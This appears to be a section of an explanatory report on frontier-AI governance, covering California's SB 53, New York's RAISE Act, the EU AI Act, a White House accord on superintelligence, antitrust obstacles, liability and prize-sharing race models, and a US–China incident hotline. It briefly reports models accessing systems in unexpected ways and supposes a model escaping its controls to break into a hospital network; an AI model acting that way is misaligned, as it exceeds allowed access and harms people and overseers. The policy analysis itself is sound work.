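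California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. The companies' own policies already covered much of this, but SB 53 requires them to follow what they publish. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

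New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European rules go further. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how. Companies that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. Of the three, this comes closest to Anthropic's old promise to pause. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but the act's duties still apply to Meta. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent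 of their worldwide revenue.

A strength of these laws is how widely they apply. A company that considers the danger imaginary has the same duties as one that fears it, and so does a foreign company that wants to sell in Europe.

### What a company can still weaken

Suppose a company that promised six months of testing before each release wants to cut it to two. If the promise is in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the company cannot shorten the testing without changing the text. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. It must still have a framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it does.

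A company can still cut a safety measure, however. California requires companies to describe their safeguards but sets no minimum for most of them, so a company can comply while promising and doing little. The European code gives companies less freedom. Each company first chooses how much risk to accept, but a regulator can question that choice.

Companies can also keep their legal duties apart from their more ambitious promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI has a separate document on legal compliance. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to drop. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but the law did not require the company to keep that promise.

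The laws preserve disclosure better than they preserve other safety measures. According to Williams and Freund, the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced when it dropped the pledge contain much of the information that California and the European code now call for. If Anthropic stopped writing the reports, it would still have to give regulators much of that information. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. The reporting duties limit how far companies can do that, although some of the reports go only to officials.

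### Why a law is harder to withdraw than a promise

Anthropic's board could change its policy in an afternoon, while repealing SB 53 would take a majority in both houses of California's legislature and the governor's signature. The harder repeal process is enough to make the law more durable, but this durability counts as path dependence in Pierson's narrow sense only if each step made the next one in the same direction easier.

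There is some evidence that companies' safety frameworks shaped later laws. California lawmakers first considered a different approach in SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. By the time they tried again, several companies had published frameworks, and it was easier to pass a law requiring companies to do roughly what they said they already did. California's law then gave New York a model to copy. Each new law in the same form costs companies less to follow because they have already hired the staff and written the documents, which also gives them a reason to prefer that form over an unfamiliar one.

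The same process may have made stronger laws less likely. New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk to match California. If legislators in other states do the same, a duty to publish and follow a policy could become the standard because it came first, as QWERTY did, even if a minimum level of safety would protect people better. But legislators might have chosen disclosure anyway because companies resist it less, so the order of events doesn't show whether coming first made the difference.

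The main threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so it would take Congress or a court to override SB 53. In November 2026, Amodei still cited SB 53 when discussing the risk assessments he wants legislation to require.

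A federal law could strengthen or weaken safety measures. If Congress adopted stricter rules for every developer, companies could no longer gain by choosing a lenient state. If it adopted weak rules and barred states from adding to them, only a later Congress could strengthen them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules are separate from the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models.

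### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. He called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though it states that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

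The Accord asks each company to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of its board to oversee the results. It gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

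| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

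The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI had paused training twice in 2026 after its models accessed systems in such ways.

The Accord's greatest achievement may be who signed it. Meta had refused to sign the European code, and xAI had received a failing grade for safety that summer, yet both agreed to outside audits alongside companies that distrust them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rivals with different values can agree to a voluntary text like this because it requires little that any of them objects to.

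Joining is voluntary, however. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*), and no Chinese or European developer has signed either. A signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

Compliance is also hard to check from outside. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the Accord doesn't say when the auditor must finish or require the company to publish the findings. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could hire a respected auditor, ask it a narrow question, and truthfully report that it had complied.

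### Audits without a speed limit

The Accord does not directly address the advantage of being first. Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the Accord and concluded that it would not slow them down, because each company remains free to decide how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable.

Audits could still reduce the danger by leading companies to do more safety work. Gan tested this by raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 percent to 25 percent. Without a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 percent to 54 percent, partly because safer development makes speed less dangerous. The companies respond by raising the share they devote to research from 50 percent to 75 percent, which is all the computing power left after safety work. Adding a common rule on speed brings the probability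 of catastrophe down to about 4 percent.

Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive instead. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and the companies kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster pace cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

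By this reasoning, making the Accord's four steps compulsory would barely weaken each company's reason to hurry. But the model may understate the effect of audits, because it treats safety work and speed as separate choices. OpenAI's new controls delayed its research in 2026 without any limit on speed. An auditor who could block a training run until the company fixed a fault would have the same effect, but the Accord gives auditors no such power.

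Amodei's proposed legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The first three resemble existing laws and the Accord. The last two address speed directly and, if they applied to everyone, would move the industry towards the kind of common rule that Gan studied. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge obliged it to push harder for regulation, and by November Amodei, its chief executive, was doing so.

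### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among the companies to slow down together could be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to delay better products could be one.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on this ground. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers cite the executives' public support for a slowdown as evidence of an unlawful deal. To win, they would have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Rivals can make similar public statements without one, and the companies' conduct that autumn does little to support the claim, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models five days after the suit.

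A real agreement would face more legal risk. Courts judge many agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", which weighs how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that the rule does not allow a defence based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who defended an agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

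Agreements on technical standards are easier to defend. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. He thinks his results support treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says they do not prove that an exemption would be harmless. In his model, slower research leaves more computing power for serving customers, but they wait longer for better AI. Since his model has no prices, it can't show whether customers would be better or worse off.

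Even the Accord may raise the problem, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. A meeting about how to test for dangerous biology is probably safe. A meeting about when each company plans to release its next model is much riskier, but rivals need that information if each will hold back only while the others do.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman said the work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies which discussions are legally safe, and can revise it if companies abuse it. But customers could still sue, and a cautious company lawyer may still advise executives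 to stay away from these discussions.

A law avoids most of the antitrust problem. Competitors may lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves, and a company that obeys a limit Congress sets on the pace of AI development has not conspired with anyone. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want to slow down another reason to seek legislation.

### Making dangerous deployment expensive

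Governments could also let each company choose its own speed but change what it gains or loses from that choice. One proposal is to make whoever deploys a dangerous AI pay for it, and Tan calculates how large the payment would have to be.

The cost of a catastrophe, *D*, does not affect the decision to go first in his model, because both players bear it. A private liability, *L*, which only the player that deploys has to pay, does affect it. With *π* again the chance that the AI works as intended and *I* the cost of deploying it, the player will wait until the AI is worth

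[*I* + (1 − *π*)*L*]/*π*.

For the two players together, deployment is worthwhile only above

[*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*,

because both would suffer the catastrophe. The two amounts are equal when *L* = 2*D*, so the liability must be twice what the catastrophe would cost one player.

With the figures used earlier (*I* = 10, *D* = 100, *π* = 0.8), the effect is:

| Liability | Value of the AI at deployment |
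|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |

A global catastrophe might destroy both the player that caused it and the courts that could make that player pay. Tan therefore wants the money set aside in advance, either in an account controlled by an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The player would lose the money if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, even if the AI did no harm.

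Tan admits that nobody could post 2*D*, because *D*, the cost of global ruin, exceeds what any company or government owns. He argues that the rule is still useful for disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of a power grid, and that a smaller deposit would delay deployment somewhat. The table supports his argument about smaller deposits, since even a quarter of the full liability doubles the value at which the player deploys.

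The size of the deposit needed also depends on what triggers its loss. In Tan's formula, the player loses the deposit only if the AI fails, which in this example happens one time in five. Under the certificate rule he describes, a player that deploys without a certificate always loses it. A deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D*, or 40 instead of 200, would then be enough to raise the threshold for uncertified deployment to 62.5. This calculation is not in Tan's paper, and it still gives an impossible sum if *D* is the value of civilisation. The rule also relies on the certifier to identify dangerous AIs, because a player that obtains a certificate for one loses nothing.

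Liability can work even when rivals disagree about the danger, because a company that thinks the risk is imaginary still loses its deposit if it ignores the rule. But it deters only those who care enough about the money. Tan warns that a player who expects to dominate the world by winning may think the deposit worth losing. A government that fears its rival's values might think so too, and no court could make it post a deposit.

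### Sharing the prize

Prize-sharing works on the other side of the decision, by making it less costly to lose. If the player that comes second receives a share *S* of the AI's value, Tan finds that both will wait as long as their joint interest requires when *S* is at least

(1 − *π*)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*].

In the same example, the required share is 20/50, or 40 percent. It rises with the size of the catastrophe but never exceeds half. At half, neither player gains anything by going first, so neither has to deploy early for fear that the other will.

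Tan suggests erring on the side of too large a share, because deploying too early could do unlimited harm, whereas the harm from waiting too long is limited. People who would die of a disease that the AI could have helped cure might not accept that waiting does little harm.

One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds one to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Each company pledges a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes if it wins. The companies may not fully share the aims of those causes, so the report gives them a "donation enmity", *d*, which measures how much a company dislikes seeing the money go there, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The pledge then reduces the enmity between companies by the factor

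(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

If two companies know each other's capabilities, with *μ* and enmity both at 1, and each dislikes the donations only slightly (*d* = 0.2), these formulas give:

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 22% | 0.58 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

The companies do better by donating the prize because they are much more likely to avoid a disaster, and because the loser values the donations much more than it would have valued its rival's profits. They gain more from joining the clause when the race is more dangerous. The report also finds that companies seldom want to leave the clause after learning who is ahead.

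Differences in values affect *d*. If a company would consider the donations as bad as a disaster (*d* = 1), the factor is 1 and a partial pledge of any size has no effect on the race. A fund that paid for vaccines might satisfy Anthropic, Meta and xAI, while one that promoted a political system would be useless between governments that disagree about politics. The rivals have to find something they are all content to pay for, even if they disagree about how AI should behave.

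To stop companies from waiting for others to join first, the clause can be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed. No company then risks giving away its prize while a rival keeps its own. But a single developer that prefers to race can block the clause indefinitely by refusing to sign.

Enforcement is a harder problem. The promise falls due just when the winner may be powerful enough to ignore the courts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges this and replies that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, but that incentive does not guarantee that such ways exist. Handing over company shares in advance might be more convincing than promising future profits, though a winner able to defy a court could presumably defy its shareholders as well.

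### Rivals in another country

No legislature can bind every developer. European law applies to foreign companies that want European customers, but a Chinese developer that sells mainly in China can avoid it, and a government building AI for its own army doesn't need customers. Strict domestic rules may let such a rival overtake the country that adopts them, as happened with some of the rules Gan tested in his model of two countries. A common rule can bind these rivals only if their governments accept it.

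The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when the White House announced measures during President Xi Jinping's state visit. The measures were to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the measures in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline suits rivals with different values because both sides can want it for their own reasons. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes its controls and breaks into an American hospital network. Without warning from Beijing, American officials might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. A call would give them a reason to investigate before retaliating, even though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 despite disagreeing about most other things.

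But the hotline doesn't require either country to slow down, and it leaves the prize for winning as large as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on each side quickly seeing whether the other has kept going. Accident reports don't provide that information, and a government could report every accident promptly while secretly doubling its research.

Tan writes that monitoring would need to include checks on computing hardware and compulsory audits by outsiders. He expects it to reduce the pressure early in a race, because a leader who knows that its rival is years away from success has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could do harm, because a government that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe AI immediately to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore proposes combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the loser has less to fear. Between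 countries, this would require the winner to share money and power with a government it distrusts.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and to keep limiting exports of advanced chips. Both could help, since a follower with fewer chips is less able to catch up while the leader pauses. But China may see the limits as proof that the United States wants a permanent lead, which would make the two countries more hostile and an agreement harder to reach. Supporters of the limits can answer that China has less reason to negotiate if it expects to win. The hotline shows that the two governments can agree on something while the limits are in place, but it is far less demanding than an agreement on speed.

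### Who benefits from a common rule?

A rule that binds everyone can also favour those who helped to write it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their advantage. Critics can point to the origin of the Accord as an example. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said that Meta's chief executive began thinking about the Accord during the state dinner for Xi, and later reports credited him with the draft. The six signatories will also meet to set standards that their competitors may one day have to follow.

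How much a safety rule favors large or leading companies depends on the rule. SB 53's main duties do not apply below $500 million in revenue, so most of the cost falls on large companies. Compulsory audits burden small companies more, because an audit takes a larger share of a start-up's income. A limit on speed protects the leader most, because a challenger can't overtake by working faster if every company slows down equally. Anthropic had one of the industry's strongest models when Amodei proposed such a limit, so the limit would serve both its commercial interest and its safety interest. That does not make the proposal insincere or mistaken.

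Rules can also impose one side's values in the name of safety. China's rules on generative AI, for example, make developers accept political restrictions along with security checks. An American rule could do something similar if it classified political views that officials disliked as safety risks. Rivals who disagree about politics have good reason to reject a rule that gives their opponents this power, even if they accept all its provisions on biological weapons.

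A safety rule is easier to keep in force among rivals with different values if it is narrow. A government that censors its newspapers and one that does not can both want to stop a model from helping to make a plague, and inspectors can test for that without deciding how the model should discuss elections. But a narrow rule leaves out many of the harms rivals disagree about most, such as surveillance, so it would not protect people from surveillance by a government that favours it.

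Negotiators could also give the rule an expiry date, so that those who fear lock-in would not be accepting it forever. If a speed limit ended after three years, a challenger could then argue for better terms, and everyone could see whether the danger had been as great as the limit's supporters said. But every developer would also know when the race was due to resume, and would have three years to prepare for it.
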